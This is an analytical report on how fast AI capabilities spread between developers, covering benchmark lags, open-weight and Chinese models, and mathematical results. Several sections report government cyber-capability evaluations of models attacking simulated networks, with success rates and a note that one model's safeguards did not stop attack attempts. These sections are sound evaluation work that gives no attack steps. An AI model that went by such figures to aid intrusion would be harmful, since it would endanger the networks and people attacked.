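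Eight weeks is a generous reading of "weeks", since most people would call anything longer "months". "Matches" should mean that the rival scores as well, within the margin of error, on several tests that outsiders run and that neither company chose. Whoever checks the claim has to pick capabilities by how large an advance they were at the time, because a list of famous cases of fast copying would guarantee that the claim looks true. The claim is false if rivals have failed to match half or more of the capabilities after eight weeks, even if they match them later.

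GLM-5 wouldn't support the claim, because it fell well short of Opus 4.6 on fresh coding tasks. A model that did match the leader would support it, whether its developer had copied the leader or worked independently. Showing that the leader's release caused the match would also require evidence that the rival changed its plans afterwards, or at least that it didn't already have a comparable internal model. For questions about misuse, the claim needs a stricter condition, that the rival publishes the model's weights within eight weeks rather than only offering it as a service.

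## Measured gaps between developers

Nobody appears to have run that eight-week test on a fair sample of capabilities. Researchers have instead measured how far apart developers are in overall ability, and the gap depends heavily on which developers they compare. The leading American companies are usually within weeks of one another, although Google was further behind for much of 2026. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly three to six months. Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and 2025.

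### Turnover among the leading companies

Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee counted how long each model stayed at the top of the ECI, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. GPT-4 led for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead has changed hands 17 times since then, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks. The second-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

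The median is calculated over models rather than companies, so a model's time in the lead also ends when its own developer releases a higher-scoring one. By Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro led for seven weeks before GPT-5.5 replaced it. Some leads are also too small to be reliable. Grok 4 passed o3 in July 2025 by less than a fifth of a point, while the uncertainty interval around each score is about ten points wide. The order of two models can also change between sets of scores. In an earlier set from Epoch AI, covering models up to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2. In the May 2026 set, GPT-5.2 was ahead by a fraction of a point.

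A more basic problem is that the lead can change quickly even if no company learns from another. Suppose four companies each improve by one point every four weeks. Each releases a model every 16 weeks, and their launches are four weeks apart.

| Week | Company releasing a model | Score | Previous leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 100 | 99 |
| 4 | B | 101 | 100 |
| 8 | C | 102 | 101 |
| 12 | D | 103 | 102 |
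| 16 | A | 104 | 103 |

The lead changes 13 times a year, although the four companies are equally capable the whole time. If each company released a model every 32 weeks, with launches eight weeks apart, each stay at the top would last twice as long, even though no company would be learning any faster or slower. Developers have released models more often since 2023, so their schedules probably explain some of the fall from a year to seven weeks.

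A company whose research is always behind can still have the top-scoring model for a while. If D's research ran three weeks behind the others', its week-12 model would score 102.25, still above C's 102. If D were five weeks behind, the model would score 101.75 and D would never lead. Rapid turnover at the top is therefore good evidence that companies are close together, but it doesn't show that copying keeps them close. GPT-4's year at the top is more informative, because a rival with an equally good model is unlikely to have waited that long to release it.

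Staggered launches can also make equal companies look unequal. Just before week 16, A's best public model is still the one from week 0, which B beat in week 4. A appears to be 12 weeks behind, although its unreleased model is as good as anyone's.

A public gap between developers can close abruptly, as Google's did in 2026. In early September its newest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157 on the ECI, a level OpenAI had reached in March. On 13 October, Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public. Mantell and Stewart report that it scored 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released six weeks earlier. This one release cut Google's public lag from about six months to six weeks, though the company's researchers must have caught up more gradually.

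### Open-weight models and the closed frontier

In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better.

The measured gap depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, the researchers recalculated the index many times, each time using a random resample of the benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, so a model that lost 94 times out of 100 would count as level. When they instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the average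 gap grew from four months to six.

The difference in scores fits the longer figure better. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, that is almost seven months of progress, with an interval from six months to more than nine. Four months is the figure people are most likely to quote, but it resolves the uncertainty in favor of the open-weight models.

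Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, in October 2025. The increase is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the earlier average covered almost three years and the later one only five months. The scale also changed between the two. Epoch AI compared the 7-point gap to the one between o3 and GPT-5, which was about 6 points on the October scores but less than 3 on the May scores.

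The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. AISI thought the gap had narrowed over the previous two years.

Raschka provides the most recent estimate, from 3 December 2026, using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. He counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. This method gives a shorter gap than the other usual ones.

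| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

These lags show no steady trend, even without Ergo, which was not the best open-weight model when it came out. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 and Ergo's from 175 to 177. Raschka's headline figures of about three months for Kimi and six for Ergo are based on the 3 December lags.

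A lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model, so measuring on release day gives the smallest lag. If a follower is always two months behind when it releases a model, and releases one every three months, its average lag over all days is three and a half months. Raschka's 64 days and Epoch AI's four months are therefore closer than they look.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also comes close to passing the eight-week test. Moonshot began selling it as a service 52 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, and Raschka considers the two models on par. However, this comparison covers one model on one general index, while the test requires several independent measurements of particular capabilities. It still shows that a company outside the leading three can sometimes get within eight weeks of a recent flagship model.

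Raschka's figure of 95 days for Kimi K3, its predecessor, falls between scaling01's estimates of 1.5 and 5 months, which are based on two other indices. When scaling01 fitted trend lines through many models from each country, the gaps were about 3 and 6 months. The shorter figure in each pair comes from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, and Moonshot's models are strong at both. scaling01 considers that index a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general ability.

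Forecasts of how long followers will take to catch up are less reliable still. In July, scaling01 predicted that Moonshot would match Claude Mythos Preview around 23 December, with a 90% interval starting on 7 November. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and it scored higher on Raschka's index than Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 considers about as capable as Mythos Preview. By that measure, Moonshot caught up six and a half months after Mythos Preview was announced, before the forecast interval began. However, the forecast used the ECI, on which Moonshot's models have tended to look weaker.

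### Why the choice of benchmarks matters

A benchmark that was hard two years ago can give very different models similar scores. Suppose two models have capabilities of 160 and 150 on an ECI-like scale. On an old test with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.15, the ECI's formula predicts scores of 99% and 95%. On a new test with a difficulty of 160 and the same slope, it predicts 50% and 18%. Someone who used only the old test would conclude that the weaker model had almost caught up.

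Cloutier and colleagues split the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and tested each era's models on benchmarks from that time. For the first era, they compared Meta's Llama 2 70B with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on school mathematics, short programming exercises, trivia and general knowledge. They ran most of the tests themselves, using the software and hardware people would have used for the open-weight models at release.

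One study found that in each new era, open-weight models took half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the era's first closed model. This is compatible with Epoch AI's finding that the gap grew slightly, because the two studies measure different things. By the time an open-weight model matches the era's first closed model, closed developers have usually released something better. Open-weight developers can therefore match each era's first model sooner while remaining just as far behind the current leader.

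The cycle of breakthrough and catching up that Cloutier and colleagues describe would make the gap widest early in an era, so an average gap depends on which part of the cycle it covers. scaling01 tentatively dates the rise of agentic models to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so Epoch AI's window from January to May 2026 may cover a time when the gap was near its widest. The halving rests on only two comparisons between successive eras, and on judgement about which models and benchmarks represent each era, so it could easily fail to continue.

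### The gap in cybersecurity

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compares models on a version of the ECI that covers only cybersecurity. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored highest among the open-weight models, at 160. That put it above GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and below two models released in April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). By October the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

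AISI had found a smaller gap in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that suit a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that usually require ten years' experience. On these tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

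AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole computer networks, in which a model has to complete many steps in the right order. On one of them, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leading model for hacking even then. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan.

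AISI estimated an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Its figure differs from Barry's partly because AISI counts up to the open-weight model's release, while Barry counts up to October. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by 21 August, when Cloutier and colleagues wrote about it. Counting to that date would give a lag of about four to five and a half months, within AISI's range.

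Open-weight models had caught up with the closed models of early 2026, but AISI cautioned that the narrowing might not last, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded. Six months after those two models launched, GLM-5.3 had still not matched either of them on Epoch AI's index.

### China and the United States

The seven-month average for Chinese models comes from Epoch AI, which found that the gap ranged from four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model and calculated how long ago the best American model had last scored no higher. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal.

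The 14-month maximum comes from GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. That gap also raises the average. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released that April. According to scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 surpassed o3 in January 2026, nine months after o3's release, and Kimi K2.6 surpassed GPT-5 in April, a little over eight months after GPT-5's release. scaling01's estimate of about five months for Kimi K3 in July suggests that the gap then shrank towards the low end of Epoch AI's range.

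Epoch AI found an average gap of three months for open-weight models and seven for Chinese ones over nearly the same period, even though almost all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The gaps differ partly because Meta, an American company, made some of the best open-weight models in 2023 and 2024. The generous 5% rule for open-weight models probably explains much of the remaining difference, since the gap under the stricter rule was six months in 2026. By late 2026 Chinese open-weight models led American ones, with Amazon's Ergo about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's figures.

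### Models that run on consumer hardware

Capabilities take longer to reach home computers. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

Epoch AI gives Google's Gemma 3 27B, from March 2025, a score of 131, with an interval from 124 to 133. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out almost nine months earlier, scores 130. At four bits per parameter, Gemma's 27 billion parameters take up about 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card. Compressing a model this much can make it slightly worse, so the version on a home computer may not quite match the one in the benchmarks.

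The one-year figure dates from more than a year ago, and the best open-weight models have since become far larger. Kimi K3 would need about a hundred times as much memory as Gemma at the same level of compression. Someone with a gaming computer can't run a model with the same ability until a developer makes a much smaller one.

### Why the true gaps may be larger

All these measurements leave out models that developers keep to themselves. Amazon's Ergo reached Claude Fable 5's level 25 weeks after Fable's public release. The lag would be 40 weeks if counted from the day Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview, which is roughly equivalent to Fable. Amazon presumably also had Ergo for some time before publishing it, which would shorten this lag. scaling01 thinks American developers test their models more thoroughly than Chinese developers do, which could add about a month to the true gap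 between the countries.

An unreleased model can also make a follower seem to be catching up just before the leaders pull ahead again. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above it on the Intelligence Index. scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and that nobody would be talking about China catching up if they had released them. Both companies released them within seven weeks. Moonshot then had further to go to catch up, although the releases didn't change how long ago the leaders had passed Kimi K3's level.

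Tuning a model to public benchmarks makes its developer look less far behind than it is. If tuning adds two points to a model's ECI score without making the model more useful, the developer's measured lag shrinks by about seven weeks. Epoch AI warns that its four-month estimate of the lag for open-weight models may be too low, because these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

Results from less familiar tests fit that warning. Mantell and Stewart report that, on 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own daily work, the leading closed models were strongest on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. On a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs, Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind. Besides tuning, another possible reason is that developers with less compute may concentrate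 on programming and other popular uses and fall further behind elsewhere.

The British government's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, which Moonshot had left out of its published results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. One, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scores how far it gets towards taking control. The other is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

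| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it chose | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for hacking, but it was much further behind the leaders than its rank on the Intelligence Index suggests. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models completed it in six and seven.

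The institutes called their results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They also reported differences in performance without converting them into months. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route for an attacker, so finishing it doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-protected company. The evaluation also isn't evidence that Moonshot inflated its hacking scores, because it had published none. The results do show that a model close to the frontier in everyday work can be far behind it in hacking.

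Other choices in these tests make the gap look larger. AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models in its own study, so it probably underestimated them slightly. In the joint evaluation, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public can use those models only with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For someone looking for help with hacking, the practical difference between Kimi K3 and the American models was therefore smaller than the difference in their scores.

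## How long particular breakthroughs took to be matched

Two developers can be equally capable on average even if one gains a particular ability a year after the other. Six breakthroughs since 2020 have clear enough dates to be tracked individually. They are all famous, so they aren't the fair sample that the eight-week test needs, but comparing them helps explain why some lags were much longer than others. Each lag in the table starts on the day a developer first showed its result to the public, even if outsiders couldn't use the model yet.

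| Breakthrough | First shown | First match by a rival | First open-weight match | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | Gopher (DeepMind): finished after 7 months, announced after 19 | OPT-175B (Meta): 23 months, for approved researchers only | Average benchmark scores |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic): about a year | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta): 16 months at most | Score on a general index |
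| Reasoning before answering: o1-preview (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek's preview model: 69 days | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba): 77 days. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model: 130 days | Competition mathematics |
| Attacking a whole simulated network: Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI): 23 days at most | Kimi K3 (Moonshot): about 16 weeks, but only a partial match | Completing the same AISI test |
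| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI) | 26 October 2026 | Anthropic: 5 days at most | None known | A proof of the same result |
| Proof that VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic) | 23 November 2026 | OpenAI: under 4 hours | None known | A proof of the same result |

### GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write passable articles after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier, traces its spread through case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, but published nothing about it until December 2021, so outsiders would have thought DeepMind was 19 months behind. Cottier estimates that DeepMind held back its paper for nine months and OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four, both partly to delay wide access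 to a powerful model.

DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and compute to build something like GPT-3. In Cottier's view, they hadn't realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve with size, until OpenAI showed them. The knowledge that diffused to them was mainly that the project was worth the money. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had kept its findings to itself, anyone else would have taken about six months to make the same discovery, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

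Most other developers couldn't afford the compute to replicate GPT-3, and the next biggest obstacle was finding people experienced in training such large models. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried but managed only about a sixth of the training compute, and its model was much worse. Meta's attempt, OPT-175B, took 23 months. By then, better chips and free software had made replication far cheaper. Cottier puts the total compute cost, including experiments, at $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B.

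OPT-175B counts as a match for GPT-3 only because Cottier treated average scores within 2% as equal. Cottier later accepted that it was very likely much less capable overall. Meta also gave the weights only to researchers it approved. In November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could yet freely download a model that was clearly better than GPT-3. By that stricter standard, the open-weight lag was more than 29 months.

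GPT-4 was an outlier when it came out, as The Decoder notes. Its year in first place is hard to reconcile with the four-minute-mile theory, because every rival knew from the first day that such a model was possible and that customers would pay for it. But rivals still had to find the compute and work out the model's size, data and training method, which OpenAI kept secret. Open-weight developers took up to 16 months to match it. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and no closed model had scored as high on Raschka's index until that May, so Llama must have scored higher than the original GPT-4.

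### Reasoning models

DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, much sooner in competition mathematics, though it still trailed in science. On 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview's release, DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model on its chat site. By DeepSeek's figures, the model scored 52.5% on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, against o1-preview's 44.6%, but 58.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against o1-preview's 73.3%.

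Alongside o1-preview, OpenAI published results on 12 September for the full o1, which it hadn't yet released and which scored 74% on the same competition. In one subject, therefore, DeepSeek's preview matched the weaker of two models that OpenAI already had.

DeepSeek kept the preview's weights private. Eight days after the preview's release, Alibaba published the weights of a similar model, QwQ-32B-Preview, which also did better than o1-preview at competition mathematics and worse at science. DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, nearly matched the full o1. DeepSeek reported 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for o1, though R1 was about four points behind on the science questions. OpenAI had released the full o1 46 days earlier, on 5 December, and had published its first o1 results 130 days before R1's release.

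R1 compares less favorably on Raschka's index. The index counts R1's 130-day lag from the release of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, so by this measure R1 had at best matched o1-preview and was still behind the full o1.

DeepSeek probably matched o1 partly by replication and partly by building on its own earlier work. R1 relied on a reinforcement-learning algorithm from a DeepSeek paper on training models to do mathematics, published in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. DeepSeek would have learned from OpenAI's success that this line of research deserved much more compute. It also had a strong pretrained model to build on, so it could skip pretraining, the step that had kept most developers from matching GPT-3.

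### Meta after Llama 4

Seventy-five days before Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper describing how it had trained the model. Llama 4 still came out without a reasoning version. Meta released nothing else at the frontier for a year, despite having one of the industry's largest computing budgets and spending $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI, whose founder it hired to lead a new laboratory.

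Muse Spark, Meta's return to the competition in April 2026, only matched the ECI score that OpenAI had reached in December 2025, which put Meta about four months behind. Meta had been much closer in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B trailed the best closed models by 71 days on Raschka's index. Meta trailed on both indices, though they aren't directly comparable.

Meta failed to match o1 when other companies did. This is consistent with the claim that capabilities reach at least one rival within weeks, but it contradicts the looser and more common claim that rivals in general catch up that quickly. The time to the first match leaves out every company that took longer or gave up. Meta's case therefore matters as much as DeepSeek's for forecasting how many companies will be at the frontier in two years.

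### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released before the end of the same month, also completed the network in three of ten attempts, matching the headline result within 23 days. OpenAI can't have trained a model from scratch in that time. Even if word of Mythos had leaked on 24 February, when Anthropic's staff first had access to it, OpenAI would have had only about nine weeks.

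AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a further reason to doubt copying. It tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long human experts would need. That length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both rose well above this trend in the same month. Two companies with similar resources and methods could easily reach the same point at the same time. It would be less likely for OpenAI to have stolen or reconstructed Anthropic's method and finished the work within weeks.

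Anthropic may still have been ahead. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, but two equally good models would differ by as much as it and GPT-5.5 did in about a third of such comparisons. Better evidence is that the later version completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that network before. GPT-5.5 had therefore matched Mythos on one of AISI's two networks.

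By late July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones. UK AISI and CAISI don't name the four, so it isn't clear whether a Google model had completed it by then, or when one first did.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete the simulated network attack. Moonshot launched it 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and planned to publish the weights within 11 days, by 27 July. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot published them after the test. Kimi K3 only partly matched Mythos Preview, because it succeeded in one of ten attempts and on average got about as far as Opus 4.6, a model five months older.

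Other testers found the same mixture of real progress and unreliability. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found Kimi K3 much more dependable over long tasks than GLM-5.2, but Kimi K3 solved nothing in a harder set of tests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, describes the model as brittle in places despite exceptionally strong benchmark scores. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but Irregular's results are consistent with this assessment. Any open-weight model that has since fully matched Mythos Preview took more than 15 weeks to do so.

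This shortfall matters more if failed attempts have consequences. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker who can keep trying has a better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts. At Mythos Preview's original 30%, that takes two attempts. The less reliable model mainly costs more to run on a network with no defenders, but on a real network each failed attempt might alert somebody, so reliability would matter much more.

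AISI has since built harder networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes one of them, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, no other company had publicly matched it on this test. But AISI hadn't tested any other company's models on Zero Energy, so the results don't show whether OpenAI was ahead.

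### Two disproofs and two proofs

The shortest lags were in mathematics. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In these puzzles, each condition involves three true-or-false variables, and the solver has to satisfy every condition. OpenAI released a refutation of the hypothesis on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic posted its own before the end of the month.

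OpenAI published first, but Anthropic reports that one of its internal models had found the central algorithm without human help on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI published anything. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when its model found the answer, so either company could have been first. Anthropic can't have learned the algorithm from OpenAI's publication, though it may have published sooner because of it.

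Four weeks later, the order of release was reversed. Anthropic posted a proof of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November, and OpenAI posted another 3 hours and 47 minutes later, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The conjecture is about two formulas that each combine the numbers in a square grid and differ only in some minus signs. Computers can calculate one of them, the determinant, quickly. Valiant conjectured that any circuit of additions and multiplications that calculates the other, the permanent, must grow faster than any polynomial as the grid gets larger.

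OpenAI's proof came with about 440,000 lines of Lean, the language in which a computer checks each step. To produce them after seeing Anthropic's paper, its models would have had to write more than 1,900 lines a minute. The results also differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the minimum circuit size for an n × n grid as

Anthropic: e^(c(log n)^(4/3))

OpenAI: e^(c(log n)^(5/4))

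where c is some positive constant, not necessarily the same in both. Either formula is enough to prove the conjecture, but Anthropic's is stronger for large grids. A company copying its rival would presumably have copied the better result.

The methods are harder to interpret. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, thought on a first reading that they looked similar, since both papers compress the problem and then finish with diagonalization, a classic technique. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, 张 (2026) found some shared ideas but differences at key steps. Similar methods could mean that one company had heard what the other was doing, or that two models trained on much the same mathematical literature had tried the same promising ideas.

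That second explanation has a good precedent. The Decoder's *Two teams solved the same quantum crypto problem using GPT-5.6* reports that an MIT student and a pair of professors in California independently solved the same open problem and submitted their papers three hours apart. They used the same model but took different approaches. A new tool can put a problem within reach of several groups at once, so that they solve it at about the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic were using different internal models, but the same thing could have happened if those models were about equally capable.

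### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

Another mathematical result from 2026 looks more like an idea spreading between rivals. OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations that describe flowing fluids can break down. The night before, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced a breakdown in the simpler Euler equations, which he had found with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress during the previous week and adopted their method for the full problem.

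OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumours about where the proof came from, saying that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem independently and by completely different means. OpenAI's solution to the full problem did use a method similar to the pair's, but OpenAI could have learned it from the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Scientific American, they had developed the method over the previous few years, and Buckmaster had taken it up about a year earlier.

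The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. If Buckmaster is right, a hint from other researchers that an approach was working helped OpenAI overtake them within about a week. By OpenAI's own account, it developed the proof over a weekend. Either way, a company with a strong enough model may need very little information from a rival, and very little time to use it.

These cases may overstate how evenly matched the companies are in mathematics. Once a theorem has a proof, rivals gain little by proving it again, so the table includes only results that two companies happened to be close to at the same time. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus discusses a counterexample to an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős that OpenAI found with the help of an unreleased model. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is a much bigger example.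 Nobody can now measure how long a rival would have taken to find either result, because the answers are public.

### What separates weeks from months

In 2026, the leading closed developers matched one another in hacking and research mathematics within weeks, or even hours. In each case the follower must have done most of the work before the leader announced anything. DeepSeek and Alibaba took two to four months to match o1's reasoning, depending on how much of its ability counts as a match. Open-weight developers needed at least 15 weeks to match Mythos Preview at hacking. GPT-3 and GPT-4 took the longest to match, because followers first had to raise the money, obtain the chips and learn to train models of that size. No developer is known to have matched OpenAI's result on AISI's hardest network, and a meaningful match isn't possible for the Riemann hypothesis.

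Rivals took much longer than eight weeks to match GPT-3 and GPT-4. DeepSeek took eight weeks and 13 days to match o1-preview, even in the subject where DeepSeek did best. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within eight weeks on one of AISI's two networks, counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never released to the public. The eight-week standard doesn't apply to the mathematical results because they came from internal models.

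The lags have shortened a great deal since GPT-4, but the shortest ones are poor evidence that capabilities now spread faster, mostly because OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar capabilities. If one of them had kept its proof or its hacking results secret, the other would probably have achieved something similar at almost the same time. Secrecy would have made more difference with GPT-3, because rivals already had the means to build such a model but lacked a reason to try.

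## How a capability passes from one developer to another

Secrecy delays a rival only if the rival would otherwise have learned something useful. A rival can learn from an announcement that an idea works, and from a paper how it works. A copy of a model's weights gives it the capability itself. It can also hire the developer's researchers, train on the answers of the developer's model, steal the developer's files, or buy the same chips and data.

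### Knowing that something is possible

Rivals all hear an announcement at once, but they learn little from it beyond which line of work deserves money and staff, as DeepMind did from GPT-3. They still have to do that work themselves.

A capable team can close most of the gap with a rival's system when it knows only the outline of the design. DeepMind first revealed AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, in outline, without the exact architecture or training methods. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, using roughly half as much compute. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

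A large company may need less time. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's o1 announcement. Even if that is true, Anthropic didn't release its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so Anthropic would have been more than two weeks behind.

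### Papers and published weights

A paper gives rivals the method, but they still have to find out whether it works in a much larger model. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, traces one example. In late 2024, researchers introduced Gated Delta Networks, which changed how a model carries information through a long text. By mid-2026, Moonshot and Alibaba were using related designs in their largest models. Moonshot says its version, together with other changes to Kimi K3's structure, data and training, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into capability.

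A company that buys a few servers can start building on published weights immediately. American companies do this with Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent. Thinking Machines, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling.

The largest American developers may also be using Chinese methods. DeepSeek has published several ways to shrink a model's cache, the stored record of text it has already processed. *The AI Race Just Got Awkward* (2026), an anonymous post on insufferable.dev, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted these methods, citing their falling prices for cached text. Anthropic's price fell from $0.50 per million tokens for Claude Opus 5 to $0.20 for Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's fell from $0.50 for GPT-5.6 Sol to $0.10 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

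Both companies also cut their prices for new text, but by less. At each company, cached text used to cost a tenth as much as new text and now costs a twentieth. That suggests caching itself became cheaper, but either company could have found its own way to lower that cost or simply matched the other's discount.

### Staff who change employer

Researchers who change jobs take with them knowledge that never appears in papers, including which experiments failed. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) describes two departures within days of each other in June. Noam Shazeer, who helped build Google's first chatbot based on a large language model, left for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell more than 5% the following Monday.

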